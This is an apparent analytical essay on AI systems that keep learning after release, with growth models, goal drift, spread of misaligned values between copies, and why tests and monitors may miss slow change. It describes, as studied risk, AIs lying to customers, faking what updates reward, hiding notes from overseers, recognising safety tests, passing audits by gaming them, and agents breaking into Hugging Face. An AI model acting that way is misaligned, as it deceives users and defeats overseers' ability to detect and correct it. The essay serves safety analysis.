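With *g* = 1 and *f* = 10%, the ceiling is 10 and the stock after 12 months is about 7.2. Most of the growth happens in the first year, so a straight-line projection from that year would badly overestimate later growth.

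Doubling the monthly gain and halving the forgetting both raise the stock's ceiling to 20, but the stock grows faster with the doubled gain. After a year it reaches 14.4, compared with 9.2 when forgetting is halved. A developer that wanted quick results would therefore work on the gain first.

Developers also replace their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observes that the three leading companies trade places every month or less, so customers often have a reason to switch. Suppose a new model replaces the old one every 6 months and half of the stock carries over. Let *x* be the stock just before a replacement. Over the next 6 months, forgetting reduces the remaining half to 0.27*x*, while new learning adds 4.7. The stock settles where *x* = 0.27*x* + 4.7, which gives about 6.4 just before each replacement and 3.2 just after.

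The table shows where the stock settles for different rates of forgetting, with a gain of 1 unit a month throughout. The last two columns give the level just before each replacement.

| Share forgotten each month | Never replaced | Replaced every 6 months, half carries over | Replaced every 6 months, nothing carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 2% | 50 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
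| 0% | No ceiling | 12 | 6 |

A system that never forgot anything but lost half its stock at every replacement would still stop growing at 12 units, a year's worth of learning. So once forgetting is low, the share that carries over to the replacement matters far more than improving memory further. If everything carried over, replacement would make no difference.

The stock includes only what the system learned in use. Each new model also gains ability from the developer's training, so total ability can keep rising while the part learned in use stays level. A ceiling on learning after release is therefore weak evidence of how capable the next product will be.

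### When gains speed up further gains

So far the system has gained the same amount every month, however much it already knew. If learning builds on itself, the gain depends on the capability the system already has. A common way to write this is

*dC*/*dt* = *aC*^*p*.

Here *C* is capability, and *dC*/*dt* is how fast it grows. The number *a* sets the overall pace, and *p* describes how strongly existing capability affects further growth. If *p* is 0, existing capability has no effect on further growth, and capability rises in a straight line. The equation leaves out forgetting and replacement for now.

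If *p* is between 0 and 1, a more capable system gains more each month, but the gain is a smaller percentage of its current capability, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same. Growth of 2% a month then doubles capability in about 35 months, and growth of 5% a month doubles it in about 14. If *p* is above 1, the percentage rises as the system improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

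All three systems in the next table start out growing at 2% a month.

| Value of *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 months | 59 months | 83 months |
| 1 | 35 months | 35 months | 35 months |
| 1.5 | 29 months | 21 months | 15 months |

These three systems would be hard to tell apart for the first two years, after which each is between 1.5 and 1.7 times as capable as it was at the start. After eight years, the first has reached about 3.8 times its starting capability, the second about 6.8 times, and the third more than 600 times. Under the equation, the third system's capability becomes infinite after 100 months. That can't happen in reality, because the system would run short of computing, experience or timely feedback long before then.

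Forgetting changes these results. If *p* is 1, forgetting just lowers the growth rate, so a system that gains 5% a month and loses 3% doubles in about 35 months instead of 14. If *p* is below 1, forgetting brings back the ceiling. If *p* is above 1, forgetting creates a threshold below which the system loses more than it gains and above which it grows faster and faster. A system just below the threshold might look harmless for years, then start accelerating after its developer improves its feedback or adds copies.

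More copies raise *g* and *a*, but they don't by themselves reduce *f*, raise the share that carries over, or increase *p*. They also don't remove delays, which the equation leaves out because it treats growth as continuous. If the assistant has to wait a year for each result, it must improve by 80% in each yearly round to match growth of 5% a month.

### What somebody would have to measure

To find *f*, researchers would have to test what a system had learned, let it learn other things for a month without practice on the first, and test it again. They would also need repeated attempts to separate forgetting from luck. In Tablan and colleagues' tests, an agent that passed a task passed it again on the next attempt between 65% and 88% of the time, depending on the model and the feedback. The 12% to 35% failure rate can't be read as the rate of forgetting, because Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a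 success only 70% of the time without any notes, when it had nothing to forget. With notes and corrections, it did so 83% of the time.

The share that carries over is easier to study, at least for notes. Researchers could give the old model's store of notes to its successor and compare how much each model improves with it. Tablan and colleagues did something similar with two current models. With a store that Sonnet had built, Mistral Large succeeded in about 31% of attempts at 49 tasks that it had never solved alone and Sonnet had solved at least once. When Sonnet used Mistral Large's store, it succeeded in about 32% of attempts, but there were only seven such tasks. If Sonnet itself succeeded in 60% of attempts at the 49 tasks, about half its gain would have carried over. For learning in the weights, the share would depend on how the developer trained the successor.

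To estimate *p*, researchers would need to follow one system through several large increases in capability and compare its growth in each period with the capability it already had. If doubling capability doubled the amount gained per month, *p* would be 1. They would have to hold the number of users, the computing and the quality of feedback constant. A better product attracts more customers, which raises *a*, and the resulting growth could look like learning that builds on itself. The experiment in which Qwen edited its own weights can't be used to estimate *p*, because its repeated attempts began from the same starting point.

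Singh and colleagues' learning curves are more useful, though they cover only 20 rounds in the board games and 40 in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average NetHack score from about 2,000 to about 6,000, and its fitted curve had made nine-tenths of its rise by round 11. Higher scores were still possible, since one of its games in round 10 scored over 25,000. This slowdown is some evidence against accelerating growth in this setting. But the team fitted a type of curve that must level off eventually, so the fit alone couldn't have shown a *p* of 1 or more.

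The models also learned at different speeds in different tasks. In the board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 spent on learning, compared with 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. These are rates, and neither model spent close to $1,000 at that pace. In NetHack, however, Sol's score fell. An estimate of *a* or *p* from one kind of work may therefore be wrong for another.

Any estimate of *p* also depends on the unit for *C*. If capability doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so *p* is 1 on the original scale and 0 on the logarithmic one. Benchmark designers choose their scales for convenience, and most scores stop at 100%. In Singh and colleagues' harder chess condition, Fable 5 went from 37.5% to 73.3% and Sol from almost 0% to 36.9%. There is no single correct way to compare these gains. The two models gained about the same number of points,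 but if the scores are treated as chances of winning, Fable 5's odds improved less than fivefold, while Sol's improved by a far larger factor.

For transformative AI, a better unit might be what customers would pay for the system's work, which fits Karnofsky's description based on jobs and wages. Takeover has no comparable unit, because success also depends on the defenders. An agent might take a year to double the number of power companies it could break into, then lose most of that ability in a week when the companies install a security update.

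## How an AI's goals could change as it learns

An AI that could take over would still need a reason to try. The freight assistant might learn enough about ports, banks and customs offices to do enormous damage and still keep booking lorries, because a takeover wouldn't help with any of its goals. But the experience that teaches it new skills could also give it a motive to misuse them.

Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals during deployment. Most goal drift would have nothing to do with takeover. An assistant might just become a nuisance by starting to flatter customers or leave dull jobs half done. On Carlsmith's account of when an AI would rationally attempt a takeover, drift becomes dangerous if the AI starts to care about outcomes years away, picks up goals that more power would help it achieve, or loses its aversion to things like lying. Researchers call an AI misaligned if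 it has goals its developers and users wouldn't accept. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its misalignment while seeking power.

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and Arike argue that drift is much more dangerous when nothing limits how far a system can move from the version its developer tested and nobody can read what has changed. By this standard, an AI that learns by keeping fifty pages of notes is much safer than one whose weights have been updated nightly for three years.

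### Learning from what the job rewards

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but by default nobody screens the customers' work that a system learns from afterwards. Subramani and Arike compare the effect of learning from this work to the way jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

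Suppose the freight company scores its assistant on contract renewals, and every night the system updates the assistant's weights towards whatever scored well. When the depot forgets an order, a letter that blames the weather is more likely to keep the customer than one that admits the mistake. After a few thousand such letters, the assistant will probably lie to customers, even though nobody told it to.

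The AI might learn only to make excuses for late lorries. But the damage could be wider, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Subramani and Arike note that it has many unexpected triggers. They also worry that tasks lasting weeks might push an agent towards choosing its actions purely for their consequences.

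An assistant obsessed with renewals is still far from trying to run the world, but some jobs would push an AI further in that direction than others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a search of the company's training tasks for any that rewarded goals reaching far into the real world, or in which gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. None rated highly on these criteria. A company that deployed a learning agent as a lobbyist or dealmaker would be giving it the kind of task Anthropic was looking for.

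Developers could counter changes in an AI's goals by adding some character training, which teaches a model how it should behave, to every update. Subramani and Arike are cautiously optimistic that this training will improve enough for its effects to last through a lot of later learning.

### Reflection that reorganises values

An agent could also change its goals by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians are his main example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, such as that people should keep promises and help their neighbours, and come to see such acts as ways of promoting welfare. This can lead someone to care about animals. An extreme version that counts only suffering can lead to the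 conclusion that killing everyone would be good.

The freight assistant might start with separate aims of following instructions, keeping customers informed and not putting drivers at risk. Then a manager orders it to schedule a driver past the legal limit. It refuses, and writes in its notes that all its rules exist to prevent harm. The refusal and the note both seem fine. A month later, another session reads the note and infers that instructions matter only when following them prevents harm. The assistant now has a principle that lets it overrule the company whenever it thinks it knows better.

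Subramani and Arike acknowledge that several other researchers doubt that agents will reflect on their goals like this, because an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching, and developers may train agents not to question instructions. They reply that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals. Agents could then start to question their main goals when goals conflict or when nobody knows what people would prefer. Developers may even ask agents to reflect in this way. In its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them as its own.

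An agent's goals could also change when its picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about your own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly have to decide what to value instead if it concluded that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist.

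A system with lasting memory can keep such a conclusion and reason further from it, so a slow learner's goals could change a lot through steps that each look sensible. Nobody knows in which direction they would change. Some of these changes would be improvements, and Subramani and Arike think refining goals this way will often be desirable. Their case rests on analogies with people and on what agents would find useful, rather than on observations of a deployed system reorganising its values.

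### Spread from one copy to another

If one copy in ten thousand picks up a bad goal, the other 9,999 may still behave well. The goal has to spread to become common. Some spread already happens through people. Subramani and Arike describe "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted and that convinced users to bring them up in other chats, share the prompts that produced them and post descriptions of them online. If copies shared a memory store, a goal could spread between them without people's help.

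In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research imagines an AI that in some contexts objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AIs. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory store that people can't read, so that later copies will care more about the subject. Over time the concern could grow into a long-term value strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company. Mallen allows that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

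Whether a goal spreads from one copy of an AI to others depends on how many more copies each one influences. Suppose 50 assistants read each note before somebody deletes it, and 1% of them write a similar one. Each note then leads to half a note on average, so the chain dies out after about two notes in total. If 3% write one, each note leads to 1.5 more, and the tenth round of copying produces about 58 notes. These numbers are made up, but any such chain tends to grow once each note leads to more than one other on average. A small increase in how readily copies pick up a goal from each other could therefore turn a rare fault into a common one.

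### Why goals that seek influence might win

Mallen argues that, among the odd goals that appear by chance in a large fleet of AI copies, those that involve long-term influence are more likely to spread. A habit such as writing short letters spreads if other copies happen to find it useful. But a copy that wants something to be true of the world in ten years has a reason to make other copies want it too, since they can then help. Many of these goals are also dangerous, because having more power would help achieve them. In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative, because nobody had seen a clear example or knew what kind of memory the goals would spread through.

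A critic replied under the post that deployment should produce results similar to training. The pressure is stronger in training, so if power-seeking goals are easy for a model to fall into, they will probably appear there. If they don't, the weaker and more benign selection among text memories very probably won't produce them either. The critic accepted that this argument is weaker if a developer fights scheming hard in training and then ignores it after release. On this view, copies in the near term would mostly pass on the faults that training already produces, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

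The critic also doubted that long-term goals would win out over short-term ones. A memory that helps a copy score well today will spread sooner than one that serves a plan for next year. Selecting for long-term success is possible but slow. If a company kept or deleted memories based on the results of six-month projects, it would get ten rounds of selection in five years. Daily selection would give it more than 1,800 rounds, but they would favour whatever worked that day. The critic thought the danger depends roughly on the strength of selection multiplied by the length of time over which results are judged, and saw no strong reason to expect this product to be higher after release than in training.

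Mallen answered that he expected ambitious goals to come from unusually ambitious tasks or from reflection, not to appear because they were easy to find. He also thought deployment gives an agent a better reason to protect its goals. His example is an agent whose task is to improve how people supervise advanced AI. It notices that it could score higher by cheating. If it does the honest work, the next update may favour copies that cheated, and they will inherit the project it cares about. So it has a reason to fake whatever the update rewards, to keep its real aim and continue. This reasoning is less natural in training before release, where almost nothing an agent does affects the world after the exercise ends.

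The critic came to agree that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural after release, but still disputed whether written notes could turn that thinking into scheming. A note has to work on a model whose weights haven't changed and whose training made it fairly well behaved. The critic didn't think anyone could find a note that would turn the models of the time into schemers, even with much more searching than would happen in ordinary use. Mallen agreed that good results from training lower the risk of spread, but didn't think they lower it below the risk of scheming that starts in training. He said he only weakly believed that long-term planning is the most likely way for an AI to start caring about its own spread.

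The critic seems to have the better argument about a fleet that learns through readable notes. That argument doesn't apply well to nightly merging of weights, because the well-behaved model that was supposed to resist bad notes is itself changing. The critic conceded that other forms of memory might make things worse. Even so, updates that reward a week's results should mostly strengthen the habits that produced them, so the freight assistant is more likely to drift into making dishonest excuses than into planning a takeover.

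### The claim that spread is the likeliest route

In 2026 Mallen went further, arguing in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, in which copies of a model work against their overseers in most situations and not just in a rare lapse. He compares it with deceptive alignment, in which a model already has bad goals in training. That model has to hide those goals through most of its training and testing and then act on them after release, whereas a model that turns bad only when it meets some rare, ambitious task in the real world has no bad goals to hide before then.

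The claim compares two routes and doesn't mean either is likely. Mallen thought the models of the time were still quite unlikely to go wrong this way, because they were unreliable, bad at stealth and poor at long-term planning. His argument doesn't depend on new learning methods, because copies can already influence each other through code they all work on or pages they all read, and a capable copy might gain access to the systems that give other copies their instructions. Continual learning would add more channels, and he expects the risk to grow as developers introduce it.

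### Grok and "MechaHitler"

Mallen's main real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. For several hours in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic and racist material and often called itself "MechaHitler". Mallen treats this as a character trait that arose by accident and then spread through the deployment. Grok takes in posts from X as context for its replies, so once the name had appeared there, later replies could pick it up.

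The episode shows that a fault can become common after release even if the system has no takeover plan and no lasting memory. It is weaker evidence that faults spread between copies, because users were also posting the name and the extremist material. Copies of Grok could all have gone wrong by reading the same users' posts, with little influence on one another.

It also fits the critic's prediction better than Mallen's. The trait was lurid and attracted attention immediately, which can help a trait spread briefly but makes lasting influence less likely. The kind of goal Mallen fears would have to spread while attracting much less attention.

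### What Anthropic says about spread

Mallen says Anthropic's Mythos report is the only company risk report to discuss misalignment spreading through a deployment, although Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 also had a section on the subject. In the Mythos report, Anthropic considers a case where something in a copy's work triggers misaligned behaviour, and the copy then tries to pass its new aims to other sessions. It could use code, internal messages or requests to users, but automated monitors or employees see much of the text sent through these channels. Anthropic concludes that somebody would probably notice if a large piece of such text reached hundreds of copies within a few days.

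Copies might communicate in a code that people can't read, but Anthropic considers this unlikely, since Mythos didn't seem to reason in code during training and recent models struggle to invent complex ciphers. Anthropic also expects the first attempt at spreading to fail or be obvious, which would warn the company. Messages on the open internet are monitored less, but Mythos had only a limited release. A copy might still plan a way past the company's safeguards where nobody was watching, but Anthropic judged that this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos usually showed.

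This is a reasonable argument about Mythos, and Mallen largely agrees with it, but it covers much less of what a slow learner might do. Copies in a fleet that merges weights every night can pass information through the weights as well as through text. If a goal grows a little each month, there is never a large piece of unusual information for anyone to notice, and the monitors see thousands of small changes that each look like ordinary learning. Mallen also doubts that early attempts will give reliable warning, because misaligned copies might try mainly when an attempt had a chance of working.

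He also complains, and the document confirms, that the section on spread comes at the end of the evidence and that Anthropic doesn't return to it in its overall assessment of alignment. In that assessment, Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos would not attempt any of the harmful actions considered. It attributes the remaining risk of misalignment in particular contexts to changes in how staff use the model, and doesn't mention changes in the model's own aims during that use.

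Anthropic has since become less confident, and in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports. It is less sure it can rule out serious harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts than from misalignment that appears nearly everywhere. A commentator objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be no less dangerous, since it could appear when the AI has a lot to gain. If Mallen is right, misalignment would also start to spread from this kind. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

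### Carrying on what another copy started

Misalignment might also spread without any copy intending it. Language models tend to continue whatever is in their context, including a role or a plan. If one session of the freight assistant falsifies delivery times and leaves its work unfinished, the next session may read the record and continue falsifying them.

Researchers test for this by writing a transcript in which an agent has already begun to misbehave, then placing it in a model's context as if it were the model's own earlier work. They check whether the model continues, corrects the problem or ignores it. Jordan Taylor built a small version that looks only at the model's next step. The UK government's AI Security Institute extended the idea to agents partway through sabotaging a research project. Early results indicate that leading models sometimes continue.

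Such a result is hard to interpret. The model may be playing along with a story, and models can sometimes recognise that somebody else wrote the transcript. A model that continues one act of sabotage also hasn't necessarily adopted sabotage as a goal, and it might behave well in its next session.

For slow drift, the number of handovers matters most. If misbehaviour had a 90% chance of surviving each handover from one session to the next, it would have a 12% chance of surviving twenty. A memory store changes this, because a single bad note can reach a much later session directly. In one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent's misaligned aims lasted through several rounds in which the system condensed its full context into a summary. The summaries may have carried mistaken assumptions forward.

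Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Agents in separate runs shared methods through code repositories and message boards that no developer had set up as a memory for them, and some recruited others. This is good evidence that methods and behaviour can spread, but much weaker evidence that long-term goals can, because the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

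### When corrections stop working

A developer that notices drift can correct it, and the first corrections may work well. *A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) is fiction about how such corrections might stop working. Its author wrote it in a day and doesn't consider it an accurate forecast. In the story, an AI company develops a method that lets a model score the steps in its own work and then change its weights to favour the steps it scored highly. Early faults are easy to see. A model assigned to prove a conjecture succeeds, but ignores the instruction to write up the proof and starts on harder conjectures. Another, which allocates computing power to experiments, tries to take control of more of it. The researchers fix most of these faults, and when one recurs, monitors catch it and the company restores an earlier version of the model.

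Scoring is a skill that the AIs improve with practice. They also learn which scores and explanations make researchers intervene. By 2029 the work is so specialised that only copies of the same AIs can follow it, and those copies do the monitoring. An early drive not to behave badly has turned into something closer to a drive not to do anything that makes people immediately unhappy, though no single update looks alarming.

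Part of this can happen even if the AI hides nothing. Suppose an assistant has picked up 100 bad habits, its developer's tests can recognise 90 of them, and each round of correction removes nine-tenths of the recognisable habits that are left. The first round removes 81 habits, the second about 8, and the third fewer than one. The test results improve each time, but the ten habits that the tests can't recognise remain. If those habits also affect what the assistant learns next, new problems will tend to grow from them.

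The developer can always go back to the version it released, but it would lose what the assistant has learned since. That might be an easy decision after a month. After four years, with customers depending on what the assistant has learned about their business, the developer would first want strong evidence that the assistant's goals had changed, and gradual drift is unlikely to provide it.

### Danger at a lower level of capability

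Goal drift doesn't reduce the skill an AI needs to seize and keep control. But an AI that has this skill and doesn't try to take over because its goals are good is safe only as long as those goals don't drift. Comparing drift with deceptive alignment, Mallen argues that an AI could become consistently misaligned without first being skilled enough to deceive its developer through months of training and tests.

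The spread of a goal among copies could also lead them to coordinate, which a fleet must do before its pooled knowledge becomes a threat. If most of ten thousand assistants came to share a long-term goal, they could act together on that knowledge, even if no copy became more capable.

A change in goals might also affect what the AI learns. The main weakness of slow growth is that a freight assistant mostly learns about freight. In the fictional story, AIs that have begun to value their own survival work on persuasion, finding security flaws and avoiding detection, because these skills serve their new goals. An agent that can choose some of what it practises could do the same, and would then slowly learn the skills that matter for a takeover.

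An AI far too weak to take over could still do lasting harm by influencing its successors. Anthropic lists corruption of future models' training data among the dangers it assesses for Mythos, and rates two of its three defences against this as weak. If a slow learner's records help train the next model, some of its goals may pass to that more capable successor, even if the developer replaces the slow learner on schedule.

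An assistant that starts seeking influence while it is still bad at planning is also more likely to be caught, because it will probably do something clumsy, as Anthropic expects. It would be more dangerous if the AI became capable first and its goals changed later, when it could already pursue them carefully. Slow learning could produce either order, and a developer that had watched the system behave well for years would be least prepared for the second.

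## Whether slow growth would be noticed and stopped

The argument for slow growth assumes that nobody stops the growth, but slow growth seems easier to interrupt. If the freight assistant's skill at breaking into computers grew by 3% a month, it would take about two years to double. In that time, the developer could run eight quarterly tests, replace the model, or go back to the version it first released. A developer that keeps a copy of the released version can also run it alongside the current one to see what has changed. Developers don't get that much warning when a new model is far more capable than the last on the day it comes out.

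Slow growth gives people more time to respond, but they may never see a reason to. AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after alarming incidents, but a system that improves a little every week might not cause an incident until it can do serious harm. Each update looks much like the one before, and the safety report describes a version that customers no longer use. If copies learn separately, there are thousands of different systems to check. Meanwhile, customers build their work around what the assistant has learned, so withdrawing it becomes more disruptive every month.

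Both descriptions could fit the same system. Whether anyone notices the growth depends largely on what they measure and what they compare it with.

### How a test at release expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. These results would hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stayed fixed, but the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

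Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them, though nobody intended this. Its refusals may also weaken. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, such as testing a client's network, so a system that learns from user satisfaction learns to give in. If five of every 100 people who object are lying, giving in still pleases all 100.

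CodeBot might also learn to recognise a safety test by its formal questions and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously during one. Repeating the original test would then give the same result as before, even though CodeBot's behaviour in ordinary use had changed.

The example is imaginary, but ordinary fine-tuning can have an effect much like the weakened refusals. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can damage a model's safety training. A likely reason, given by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that a model can forget its safety training just as it can forget earlier skills.

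Training can also have stranger side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. A growing skill at finding security holes would be harder to notice than talk of goblins, unless somebody tested for it.

### When steady growth becomes visible

Suppose the developer tests the freight assistant's skill at breaking into computers every three months, and the skill grows by 3% a month. Each score has a measurement error of 10%, meaning about two-thirds of scores fall within 10% of the true level.

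Between one test and the next, the skill rises by 9.3%, because 1.03³ is about 1.093. The difference between two scores contains the errors of both, so its typical error is larger than that of either score:

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14%.

To avoid constant false alarms, the developer reacts only to a rise of at least twice this error. That is a rise of about 33%, calculated with logarithms because they suit percentage growth. The true skill passes this level a little under ten months after release.

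The table shows how likely each test is to set off the alarm, depending on which earlier score the developer compares it with.

| Months after release | True skill (release = 100) | Alarm when compared with release | Alarm when compared with previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109 | 9% | 9% |
| 6 | 119 | 23% | 9% |
| 9 | 130 | 45% | 9% |
| 12 | 143 | 69% | 9% |
| 18 | 170 | 96% | 9% |
| 24 | 203 | Over 99% | 9% |

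Testers who compare each new score with the release score will probably detect the growth by the end of the first year. If they compare it only with the previous quarter's score, any one comparison will probably miss the growth, because three months of growth is smaller than the error in the comparison. This would still be true after five years, when the assistant would be almost six times as skilled as at release. The occasional alarm would also be easy to dismiss, because even a system that wasn't improving would set one off about 2% of the time, and repeating the latest test would fail to confirm a real alarm about seven times in ten.

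With the same schedule of later tests, the developer can raise the chance of an alarm at 12 months from 69% to 94% by testing its saved copy of the released version many times, which removes nearly all the error from the starting score. Fitting a trend line through the release score and the four later ones would instead raise it to about 79%, with no extra tests.

More frequent updates make comparisons with the previous version even less useful. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, growth of 3% a month comes to about 0.02% per update. Cursor's checks for regressions would not catch a dangerous skill, because it would appear as an improvement.

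The calculation favors the developer in some ways, because it assumes steady growth, a test with no maximum score, and an assistant that behaves the same in tests as at work. The most important assumption is that the developer chose the right skill to test.

### Testing the paths a system might take

Pacchiardi and colleagues think that evaluators should ideally test a learning system after every change, but that this isn't feasible for a general-purpose system that updates often and learns separately from each user. They propose studying how the system could change, by running it through many simulated histories before release and using a monitor after release to forecast how each deployed copy will change.

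In a simulated history, the system does long stretches of work and learns from it as it would in real use. Evaluators can write the work, use simulated customers who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next step. At regular intervals they switch its learning off, test its capabilities and propensities, and switch learning back on. Simulating three years of the freight assistant's work, at 100 bookings a day, would take about 110,000 bookings. One history might contain only ordinary customers, while another might include a customer who tries, week after week, to get the assistant to reveal what its other customers pay.

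The monitor would then be trained on the results, with each example containing the system's state at some point, the work it did next and its test results afterwards. It might then forecast, for example, a 20% chance that a particular copy's refusals will fall below an agreed level within three months. About a fifth of its 20% forecasts should come true, and likewise for other percentages. It should also warn when a system becomes harder to predict. The closest existing example the team mentions is a method for forecasting how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context.

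The team admits that forecasting might fail for fundamental reasons. In some systems, called chaotic, a tiny difference at the start grows until the outcomes are unrelated. This is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Similarly, two freight assistants that differed by one note in January might behave very differently by December.

A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and stay in. An assistant whose notes mostly recommend caution will keep retrieving those notes and writing more like them, while a copy that starts with a few pushy notes may get pushier. If every simulated history leads to caution, evaluators learn nothing about the pushy version. Simulation can therefore show that a bad outcome is possible, but it can't rule one out, however many histories end well.

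Even with perfectly realistic simulations, rare outcomes would be easy to miss. If 200 simulated histories all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 150 of 10,000 copies that learn separately would turn out bad.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to possible objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators can start now with systems that keep notes. Another is that filtering a system's outputs is enough. They agree that filters are useful but expect them to miss some new abilities or catch them too late. This reply is convincing for persuasion, because a dangerous letter can look like any other letter. It is less convincing for outputs such as bomb-making instructions, which a filter can recognise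 however the system learned to write them.

Another objection is that developers already do something similar when they fine-tune a model before release to see how dangerous it could become. The team answers that such tests ignore what a particular copy will experience after release. That is true, but developers could still learn a lot from them, because if deliberately training a model on hacking tasks can't make it dangerous, years of freight work probably won't either.

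### Brakes and the pressure against them

A developer can limit how far a system may drift through learning from the version it tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically re-evaluating a system whenever it drifts past a set distance. The limit should apply to behaviour, because the amount the weights have changed is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra greatly raised a small model's mathematics score by changing about one weight in 6,000.

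Caps also start to restrict a system just when it has learned a lot and its customers value it most. If a rival has no cap, the developer will be tempted to raise its own, and can point to a year without incidents as a reason. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which a system stops accumulating experience when it reaches the limit of what the monitor can reliably forecast. Some of the commercial pressure might then help safety, because a developer that wanted its product to keep learning would have to improve the forecasts first.

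What an AI learns is easier to inspect and undo if it is stored as readable notes than if it is stored through weight updates. But some skills are hard to convey in notes, so customers who want a more skilled assistant will push developers towards weight updates. Very large collections of notes are also hard to check. If 10,000 assistants each wrote ten notes a day, the developer would have 100,000 new notes to check daily and would have to leave most of the checking to another AI.

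Resetting the assistant is the most direct way to limit slow growth. If the developer returned it to its released version every year, a skill that grew by 3% a month could never get more than about 43% above its starting level. But each reset would erase a year of the assistant's experience with its customers, and the developer would lose the customer lock-in that Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects will let AI companies earn high margins.

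Customers might accept a partial reset more readily. The developer could restore the original weights and keep the assistant's notes, which would retain facts such as when Rotterdam closes but erase any skill that had built up in the weights. This would preserve much of what customers pay for and remove much of the danger, though a goal that had drifted could survive in the notes.

Chan considers current tests too expensive to run continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company uses its own model, which is updated every minute. Auditing every model quarterly would take 2,000 audits a year, and each model would still be updated about 130,000 times between audits. Chan mentions cheaper checks, such as probes that read a model's internal activity and tests of whether it behaves consistently when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic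 laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. She doubts that such checks are enough on their own.

A model may also learn to pass an audit that it takes often. Switching off its learning during the audit prevents it from learning directly from the questions. But a developer who discards every update that fails will keep those that pass, including any that improved only the model's behaviour in tests. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and using them rarely.

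An audit that delays an update gives competitors time to move ahead, so developers have a reason to keep audits short. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that tools for looking inside models will eventually make checks quicker and harder to fool. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features responsible for refusals, they could check after each batch of updates that all 50 still worked. Nobody has mature tools for tracking such features while a model learns.

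### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The developer has to assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification".

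Under an exception in the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the developer had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the developer must also have assessed the changes at that point.

So the Act lets a system learn within limits that its developer sets before release. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, explains that changes beyond those limits could create new risks and fall outside the exception. But for most of the listed uses, such as recruitment, the developer carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. CERRE notes that developers can choose how broadly to define the assessment's scope, and a broader scope leaves more room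 for learning without a new assessment.

The rule also applies to each system separately. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's developer updates it within the declared plan, and it becomes more accurate. The alarm system may then get worse, even though nobody has changed it, because the pattern of risk estimates it receives is different from the one its developer tested it on.

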